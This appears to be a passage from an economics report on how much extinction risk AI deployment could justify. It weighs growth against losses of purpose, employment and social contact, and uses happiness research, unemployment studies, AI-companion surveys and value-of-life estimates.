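The evidence on happiness favours growth. In Gallup's worldwide surveys from 2019 to 2021, countries' average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of GDP per person. Within each of the 25 largest countries, too, a given percentage rise in income goes with a similar rise in satisfaction. Stevenson and the economist Justin Wolfers looked for an income above which satisfaction stops rising and didn't find one.

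Jones's function has this shape at γ = 1. If life satisfaction measured flow utility directly, log utility would be right, and the loss of purpose would matter much less to the decision. A permanent loss worth half a year's consumption would lower the threshold for 10% growth only from 36% to 33% (computed here).

But the surveys only weakly support going that far. Scores on a scale that stops at ten can't keep rising with income forever, and nobody has surveyed a country fifty times as rich as the United States. Stevenson accepts that satisfaction might level off at some higher income. Richer countries also tend to have cleaner water, better medical care and more freedom, so part of their extra satisfaction comes from goods that a broader welfare function would count separately.

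In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener attributed this to religion, because the relationship with income disappeared once they allowed for how religious each country was. National income is also a poor predictor of whether people did something interesting the day before or felt proud of something they had done.

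In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, an everyday word for what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes reported more ikigai, but income was much more weakly linked to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life were much more closely linked to ikigai, though people who already have a sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

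Stevenson concludes that money does little to create purpose, not that it harms it. *Socioeconomic Status and Psychological Well-Being* reports a similar result from a survey. Income, education and occupation didn't predict purpose after adjusting for age, sex and marital status, but where people placed themselves in society did. People who ranked themselves highly by occupation or education reported more purpose, but those who ranked themselves highly by income did not. If people lost their jobs to AI and received payments instead, the money might not replace the purpose they had lost.

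### The job and the pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda listed five things that a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, identity and status, and regular activity. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples from studies that followed the same people over time. Unemployment lowered both life satisfaction and mental health, and the harm was greater for men than for women and grew the longer unemployment lasted. Research that controls for income still finds that unemployment harms wellbeing.

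Unemployed people are less happy than employed people partly because unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed. In an earlier review that Gedikli and colleagues cite, unemployed people were 0.54 standard deviations more distressed than employed people, but becoming unemployed raised distress by only 0.19.

An experiment avoids this problem. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. For two months, one group worked about three days a week, walking round their part of the camp and tallying their neighbours' activities. A second group got the same money without the work, and a third got a small fee for answering surveys.

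The work raised an index of well-being, which covered depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, by 0.21. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, close to the 0.26 difference between refugees who had lost a loved one to the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

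The researchers warn against applying these results elsewhere, because the refugees had no legal right to work, spent about eight waking hours a day napping or sitting idle, and mostly had symptoms of depression when the study began. The work helped because workers came to feel more valuable to their families, although the people who got only cash brought home just as much. The researchers found little sign that the company of others, or the task's usefulness to the community, made a difference.

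Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used retirement to isolate the effect of being expected to work. When long-term unemployed people retire, they have as much free time as before and roughly the same income, but nobody thinks they ought to have a job any more. In German surveys from 1984 to 2009, the life satisfaction of 696 such people rose from 6.12 to 6.47 out of 10 when they retired. People who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. After allowing for changes in health, income and family, men who retired from unemployment and had not been unemployed earlier gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. For women, the difference was close to zero.

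That expectation may be why people don't get used to unemployment. According to What Works Wellbeing's *unemployment, (re)employment and wellbeing* (2017), people usually return to their earlier level of well-being after a marriage, a divorce or the death of a spouse, but a study of 24,000 Germans found no such recovery from unemployment. Yet Hetschko and colleagues cite research in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good over a day as people with jobs, because they spent more of it on things they enjoyed. A planner who counts only how people feel from moment to moment would therefore miss most of the large and lasting loss that appears in how people judge their lives.

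These figures give a rough estimate of Δ, the change in everything besides consumption. Suppose life satisfaction is proportional to flow utility, and a score of zero is as bad as death. Someone who starts at 7.2 and loses a twelfth of their flow utility then loses 0.6 points. In the American data on working hours, just under half the population has a job. If AI took all of those jobs and affected nobody else, each worker would have to lose about 1.2 points for the average to fall by 0.6.

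The table applies this conversion at γ = 2, with every loss permanent. Apart from the first row, it is computed here.

| What each worker loses | Δ | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.35 points, the gain when unemployed Germans retire | −0.14 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 1.05 points, the gap between Germans with jobs and the long-term unemployed | −0.43 | Don't deploy | 1.1% |

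The smaller loss is about equal to the low estimate of what the freed hours are worth, so the two would cancel. The larger loss overstates the effect of losing work, because the unemployed Germans also had worse health, less education and incomes more than a third lower than the others'. The table leaves out their spouses' losses, which would make the total loss larger, since What Works Wellbeing reports that unemployment lowers the spouse's well-being too.

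Even the whole gap between the employed and the unemployed is therefore not quite large enough to cancel the gain from infinite consumption. About four-fifths of the gap would cancel the gain from 10% growth. The loss of work alone could account for that much, though it is a large share to attribute to it.

### Purpose without a paid job

Almost all of this evidence comes from societies where most working-age adults have jobs. If the harm comes from failing to do what everyone expects, it should shrink when nobody has a job. Hetschko and colleagues cite several studies that fit this idea. In Britain, for example, the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs is narrower in regions with high unemployment. Being jobless might therefore hurt each person more if AI took a third of the jobs than if it took all of them.

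Retirement shows what can happen when people may stop working without shame. Retired Americans report a sense of purpose 0.21 standard deviations lower than working Americans do, but illness or bereavement can both weaken a person's sense of purpose and push them into retirement. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, addressed this problem by using the ages at which people can claim a Social Security pension. A reduced pension is available from 62 and a full one from an age between 65 and 67. Many people retire at those ages because of the rules rather than because anything else in their lives has changed.

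In a sample of 8,113 Americans, retiring because of turning 62 raised people's sense of purpose by 0.32 standard deviations. The estimated increase was 0.37 for the first four years and 0.20 for the next four, though the later estimate could be due to chance. The people who retired for this reason were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been very satisfied with their jobs, and 48% less likely to have had above-median earnings. Many of them probably had bad jobs that made it harder to live a purposeful life.

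AI may take jobs that people find satisfying and meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how easily machines could do them. In estimates from 2013, the jobs that machines threatened were mostly the ones people liked least. In estimates from 2023, which account for generative AI, that pattern had weakened or even reversed, and AI could do tasks that belong to teachers and therapists. That doesn't mean they will lose their jobs, but the retirement study is a poor guide to how a teacher would feel about losing one.

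People without paid jobs have long found purpose in other ways. Law and custom kept earlier generations of women out of most careers, and Stevenson describes how they built their lives around children, neighbours, congregations and skilled work at home. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners then made much of that work unnecessary. At first, people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many no longer saw the point of it. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in 1963, and urged women to seek purpose in education, civic life, creative work and paid jobs. Women's participation in paid work rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century.

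Stevenson takes this as evidence that people can rebuild their sense of purpose after a technology takes away their old role. The evidence is less reassuring for AI, because many women moved from work that machines had made unnecessary into work that still needed people, and people won't have that option if AI can do all paid work. Stevenson also describes men who lost the role of provider and then withdrew from their other roles as partners, fathers and neighbours, even though they had more time for family and community.

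One point in favour of the optimistic view, which the history of housework leaves out, is that friends and parents are valuable for more than the tasks they do. A daughter's visit to her father in hospital is still worthwhile even if a robot could have kept him company. Stevenson wants societies to give carers, mentors, coaches and volunteers more of the recognition that now goes to people with careers, and to give people free time when their friends have it too.

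O'Neill and colleagues, who argue against making growth the goal of the economy, are more doubtful about leaving people to find their own purpose. They fear that an unconditional basic income would create a "meaning vacuum", and would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a job in fields such as education, mental health or restoring the environment. The refugee experiment gives this idea some support, since people benefited from a counting job that researchers had invented for the study. But it didn't test whether they would still have benefited if they had worked beside a machine that could do the counting better for free.

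### Less time with other people

AI could also change relationships without taking anyone's job. According to Stevenson, the average American spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic lowered the 2020 figure, but most of the decline came before it, and so before chatbots were common. One in three Americans now reports being lonely. AI might further reduce time with friends if it gives people more entertainment at home, or increase it if it gives them more free time.

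AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, provide a more direct test. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to one eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion daily helped less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

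The results over a longer period are less encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt a year earlier.

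The effects are small, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Users whose engagement with chatbots was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. A further reduction of 0.06 could be due to chance. The same survey measured chatbot use and time with other people, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey.

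Randomised experiments could separate cause from effect, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had people use the companion chatbot Replika for only three weeks, and similar earlier studies lasted three to five weeks. The effects probably also differ a lot between people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI companions can relieve passing loneliness in isolated people, while heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially for those with little support from other people.

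A loss of 0.6 points of life satisfaction is about a third of a standard deviation in the German data. Even if the whole association in Zhang and colleagues' study were causal, the effect would be only a quarter as large, and it would apply only to people who use AI companions more than most users do. Today's chatbots are therefore far from cancelling the benefits of fast growth. A much better companion might do more harm, because people might prefer it to their friends. Someone who stays at home with an AI also deprives their friends of company, so everyone could end up lonelier than they would like, even if each person had chosen freely.

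### A hard decade or a permanent loss

All the losses so far have been permanent. The next table, computed for this report, shows what happens if AI takes away purpose, company and standing worth half a year's consumption, but only for a limited time. It uses γ = 2 and the usual 2% discount rate.

| When the loss occurs | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
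| Never | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| First 5 years | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| First 20 years | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| First 80 years | Don't deploy | 1.5% |
| From year 20 onwards | 0% | 2.5% |
| For ever | Don't deploy | 0% |

Five bad years should hardly change a planner's decision, however much they matter to the people who live through them, but some transitions last much longer. Stevenson cites the "Engels pause" in Britain between about 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose but workers' wages hardly did. The typical person born at the start of that period had finished working before the benefits reached workers. At a 2% discount rate, the first 80 years account for 80% of the weight given to all future years, so a transition that long would be almost as bad as a permanent loss.

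The loss from joblessness seems to last about as long as people expect one another to work. The unemployed Germans became more satisfied as soon as they retired, which suggests that the loss can end quickly once that expectation is gone. A whole society would probably change its expectations more slowly, perhaps over a generation.

Lost friendships might be harder to recover. Children who grow up seeing little of other people could pass the habit on to their own children, and the damage might become obvious only after the economy depended on AI. As the table shows, a permanent loss that starts in year 20 is worse than one that lasts only for the first 20 years.

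Growiec and Prettner also worry about the loss of agency, purpose and belonging, but they put it in a different part of the welfare function, the yearly chance of extinction. They list it among the "threats to human minds" that could build up as an AI-run economy grows. Such threats raise the chance of extinction in their model, and could also leave humanity permanently incapacitated. In one version, the chance rises by the same amount every time consumption doubles, without limit, while in another it levels off.

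If idleness and loneliness enter the welfare function as an extinction risk, even a tiny effect is decisive. An extra risk of 0.1% a year would cancel the benefit of 10% growth in Jones's function at γ = 2 (computed here). But nobody has shown that idleness or loneliness raises the risk of extinction, and a function that counts them only this way records no loss of welfare for a lonely, idle population while it survives. Subtracting the loss from flow utility makes more sense, because it then counts as soon as people feel it.

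Losses large enough to outweigh faster growth are still small compared with a large gain in life expectancy. If AI raised growth to 10% and halved mortality, a permanent loss worth half a year's consumption every year would lower the highest acceptable extinction risk only from 29% to 23%. The loss would have to be worth about two years' consumption per year, or a third of the value of being alive, to make deployment a mistake even with no risk of extinction (both computed here).

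## How can health, leisure and the rest be weighed against consumption?

A formula can easily include a loss worth half a year's consumption, or two years', but it is much harder to know whether a year of loneliness or pain is really that bad, because friendship and freedom from pain have no market price. Economists estimate their value from how much money people accept for facing danger, how long they choose to work, and how they answer questions about hypothetical lives.

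Planners who refuse to put a money value on a benefit usually end up counting it as zero. For decades, the EPA put a money value on the lives saved by its air-pollution rules, with a central figure of $7.4 million per statistical life in 2006 prices. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that the agency still counts the costs to industry, which are also uncertain. In 2024, the agency had estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. If those benefits are left out, the same rule appears to bring only costs.

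### What people accept for small risks

Many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that each year one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death and pays $1,400 more. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives a value of $14 million. Researchers have to adjust for the many other ways real jobs differ. The estimate will be too low if workers underrate the danger, or if the people who take dangerous jobs mind danger less than others do.

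The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million for 2026 (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). That is almost the same as the US Department of Transportation's figure, but the range is wide, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The central value is the midpoint of the range in a review of earlier studies, updated for inflation and income.

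We calculated the values of v in the table by dividing as Jones does, but using today's consumption per person, roughly $60,000 a year. The department expects a 40-year-old to live another 40.7 years, or 23.1 if each year counts 3% less than the one before.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $6.6 million | $14.1 million | $21.5 million |
| v, with all years equal | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
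| v, with later years discounted at 3% | 4.8 | 10.2 | 15.5 |

Jones's value of 6 therefore still fits the central estimate, but any value from 3 to 15 is defensible. That whole range is far below the 432 that Growiec and Prettner's baseline implies.

For an AI that brings infinite consumption but no longer life, Jones gives a formula that shows how much v matters:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

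where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate, both 2% in the baseline. If γ is 2 and v is 6, this gives 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%, as before. If v is 3, it gives 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

The next table keeps γ at 2. Apart from the figures Jones gives for v = 6, it is computed here.

| v | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, plus other goods worth half a year's consumption | 10% growth and halved mortality |
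|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 13% | 29% |
| 12 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 27% |

Doubling v roughly halves the risk worth taking for consumption, health or leisure, but hardly changes the risk worth taking for longer life, because v largely cancels out in that case.

The planner also needs to know how v changes as people get richer. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to earnings, which keeps v constant. This is harmless when updating a figure over the next ten years at 1.1% growth a year. But if v stayed at 6 forever, flow utility would have to be 6c^(1/6), which has no upper bound, and 10% annual growth alone would justify an extinction risk of 80% (computed here). With γ = 2, v more than doubles when consumption doubles, and the same growth justifies a risk of only 4.9%.

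### From one in 100,000 to one in ten

Studies of wages and safety show how people treat very small risks. Jones's function extends those choices to large risks on the assumption that a 10% chance of death is exactly 10,000 times as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance.

Even on that assumption, evidence about small risks leaves the answer open, because people with different values of γ would respond to those risks in almost the same way. Suppose someone with an average US income could accept a risk of dying today in return for higher consumption for the rest of their life. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, they would want about $2.40 a year on top of Jones's $40,000, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. For a 10% risk, they would want almost double the consumption if γ is 1 and triple if γ is 2, and no amount would be enough if γ is 3 (all computed here).

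People may also not weigh risks in proportion to their size. Someone who hardly notices a 1-in-100,000 danger might be terrified by a 10% one, and an estimate based on their wages would then understate how much they value their life. The estimate would be too high for someone who worries too much about tiny risks.

Wages are also a poor guide to what people would pay to protect anyone else, including their children. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew the proposal in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). A model of extinction needs some value for children's lives, and the usual v is estimated from adults.

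### Weights for health

Researchers usually weigh health by asking people about illnesses. In a time trade-off, they might ask someone how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with severe arthritis. If the answer is eight, a year with arthritis gets a weight of 0.8, and the ten years count as eight quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living with arthritis and having an operation that either cures it or kills them. If they would accept a risk of death of up to 20%, the weight is again 0.8. The highest risk they would accept is 1 minus the ratio of utility with the illness to utility without it. This is the formula for δ* with a cure in place of AI, so the gamble is a small-scale version of the question about AI. Unlike a wage study, the gamble involves large risks, but the choice is hypothetical.

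By Kearsley's figures, the average 40-year-old can expect 40.7 more years but only 33.6 QALYs, so the average quality weight per year is 0.83. If AI could give that person perfect health without lengthening their life, they should accept up to a 17% risk of death to get it (computed here).

The department values a QALY at $726,000 when it discounts later years at 3%. A treatment that raised someone's weight by 0.1 for one year would be worth $72,600, which is more than the average American consumes in a year. The department calculates the value of a QALY by dividing the value of a statistical life by the discounted number of QALYs a 40-year-old has left, rather than by looking at what people pay for treatment. In effect, it infers the value of pain relief from the money people accept for a risk of death, using survey answers about illness to convert one into the other. If people who say they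 would give up a fifth of their life to be rid of arthritis wouldn't really do so, the inferred value is too high.

QALY weights also don't determine how health should enter the welfare function, including whether illness makes money more or less useful. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, studied this question using a long-running survey of older Americans, with reported well-being as a proxy for utility. If money is less useful to the sick, falling ill should lower the well-being of the rich more than that of the poor.

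"What Good Is Wealth Without Health?" found that when a person's number of chronic diseases rises by one standard deviation, an extra dollar becomes 10% to 25% less valuable than it is to someone with no chronic disease. A 2008 version of the paper had a smaller estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 17%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

This is evidence for multiplying the whole of utility by health, as Murphy and Topel do, rather than combining health with consumption. In the earlier comparison, switching to the multiplicative form doubled the threshold for 10% growth, from 6% to about 12%. But the evidence comes from people in or near old age, and it depends on rich and poor people using the well-being scale in the same way.

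### Putting whole countries on one scale

Jones and Klenow combine several goods into a single number, λ. They imagine someone who will live their life in one country without knowing how rich they will be, how much they will work or how long they will live. λ is the share of US consumption that would make a random life in the US as good as a random life in another country, such as France.

With log utility, no discounting and no growth, it follows from

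log λ = u_F × (e_F − e_US)/e_US + log(c_F/c_US) + (ℓ_F − ℓ_US) − ½(σ_F² − σ_US²).

Here e is life expectancy, u_F is flow utility in France, c is average consumption, ℓ is the utility of leisure, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption, which measures inequality. The weight on life expectancy comes from a value of a statistical life of $6 million in 2007 prices. The weight on leisure comes from the after-tax wages of Americans aged 25 to 55, assuming they choose their own hours. Inequality needs no separate weight, because log utility already makes a dollar worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

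In 2005, French people lived 80.1 years on average and Americans 77.4, a difference of 3.5%. Flow utility in France was about 4.4, so the extra years were worth roughly 15% of consumption. A more detailed calculation from household surveys gives the results below. The running totals are this report's own calculations from the published components.

| What the measure counts | France as a percentage of the United States |
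|---|---|
| Income per person | 67 |
| Consumption instead of income | 58 |
| Longer life | 67 |
| More leisure | 73 |
| Less unequal consumption | 81 |
| Less unequal working hours | 92 |

France's GDP per person is two-thirds of the US level, but its welfare is more than nine-tenths. Yet across the 13 countries with detailed data, the correlation between welfare and GDP per person is 0.98, and only Russia and Mexico change places in the ranking. Russia was richer than Mexico, but its life expectancy of 67 years cut its welfare by about 40%. The typical gap between a country's welfare and its income, both relative to the United States, is 35%. That is large, but it rarely changes the ranking because incomes differ by a factor of more than 64.

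That correlation holds because richer countries have so far also had longer lives. AI might separate the two, so the correlation may not justify a consumption-only function. Income and welfare differ more in their growth over time. In the seven countries with data from the 1980s to the 2000s, income grew by 2.1% a year and welfare by 3.1%, and the gap was almost entirely due to people living longer.

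The measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. It also treats people as living their whole lives under a single year's death rates and working hours. Jones and Klenow's 2016 appendix to *Beyond GDP?* acknowledges that the measure is therefore not good at capturing transitions, and deploying AI would be a very large one.

### Choosing between imaginary lives

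Economists can learn little from wages about the value of a close family or a clear conscience. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tried to weigh such goods by asking people to choose between them. They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and recruited Americans online in December 2011. The main analysis covers 4,608 people from varied backgrounds, though the sample was not representative of the country.

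Each person saw 30 choices between two options that differed in two to six aspects over the next four years. One option might be slightly better for their health, for example, and the other much better for their sense of purpose. Because a computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, the researchers could estimate how strongly each aspect affected people's choices. A coefficient of 0.40 means moving an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifted the average answer by 40% of the scale.

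For personal choices, the highest-ranked aspects were:

1. the overall well-being of you and your family
2. the happiness of your family
3. your health
4. being a good person and living by your own values
5. the quality of your family relationships
6. your financial security

Having a meaningful life came tenth, with a coefficient of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for freedom from pain. Life satisfaction, the measure used in most of the evidence on unemployment, came eleventh. When people voted on imaginary policies for the whole nation, freedom of choice moved from ninth place to first.

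These results are good evidence that people care about much more than consumption, but we can't calculate a Δ, the value of other goods in years of consumption, from them. Benjamin and colleagues left sums of money out of the choices to keep the survey simple, so nobody can convert the coefficients into dollars. The differences are also vague, since "much higher" health might mean recovering from cancer to one person and losing ten pounds to another.

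Some answers look too virtuous as well. Social status, power over others and having a higher income than other people received the lowest weights, close to zero or negative, although much other research suggests that people care a lot about status. The researchers suspect that people reported the preferences they would like to have. That may help in deciding what a good future contains, but it makes the weights a poor forecast of what people would choose.

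### Asking about AI

A survey could also ask people the question about AI directly. Recent polls come close but don't ask it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Most opposed developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. In Australia, 64% of people think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

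These answers suggest caution, but they don't show how large a risk people would accept. Someone might want proof of safety because they would refuse even a 0.1% chance of extinction, or because they expect the risk to be much higher than that.

National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* covers trade-offs, but not the risk of death. To extend lifespans past 120, 20% of people would accept higher taxes and 13% would accept smaller pensions, while a quarter would accept none of the sacrifices. By contrast, the planner in Jones's model would accept a 29% risk of extinction for lives of 200 years. A standard gamble about AI could test Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

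### Prices from today's world

All these weights come from people who live at most about a century and have limited goods, and they are reliable only for small changes from those conditions. Suppose AI makes everyone 50 times as rich but takes away friendships and other goods worth as much, at today's prices, as everything people now consume. At those prices, the gain is 49 times the loss. But with γ = 2, flow utility falls from 6 to 7 − 1/50 − 1 = 5.98, so people's lives are slightly worse (computed here).

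Benjamin and colleagues explain that if people prefer a balance of goods to an extreme mixture, a fall in the total at today's weights means they are worse off, however large the change. If the total rises after a large change, they could be better or worse off, so today's weights aren't enough to show that the change is an improvement.

Very long lives cause a further problem, because the value of the same future can depend on which flow utility is applied to the extra years. Jones and Klenow find that welfare in the United States is 106 times that in Malawi if they value Malawi's missing years of life at Malawi's own flow utility, and 796 times if they use American flow utility.

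With AI, the gap could be far larger. Compare 100 years at today's consumption with 200 years at 50 times as much, using log utility and no discounting. Consumption in the shorter life would have to be about a million times higher to make it as good as the longer one, while consumption in the longer life would have to fall only by a factor of a thousand to make it as bad as the shorter one. With γ = 2, no amount of consumption could make the shorter life as good as the longer one.

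The person could still decide what risk of death to accept for the longer, richer life. The most they would accept is 70% with log utility and 57% with γ = 2 (both computed here). Both utility functions start from a v of 6, so studies of small risks can't show which figure is right.
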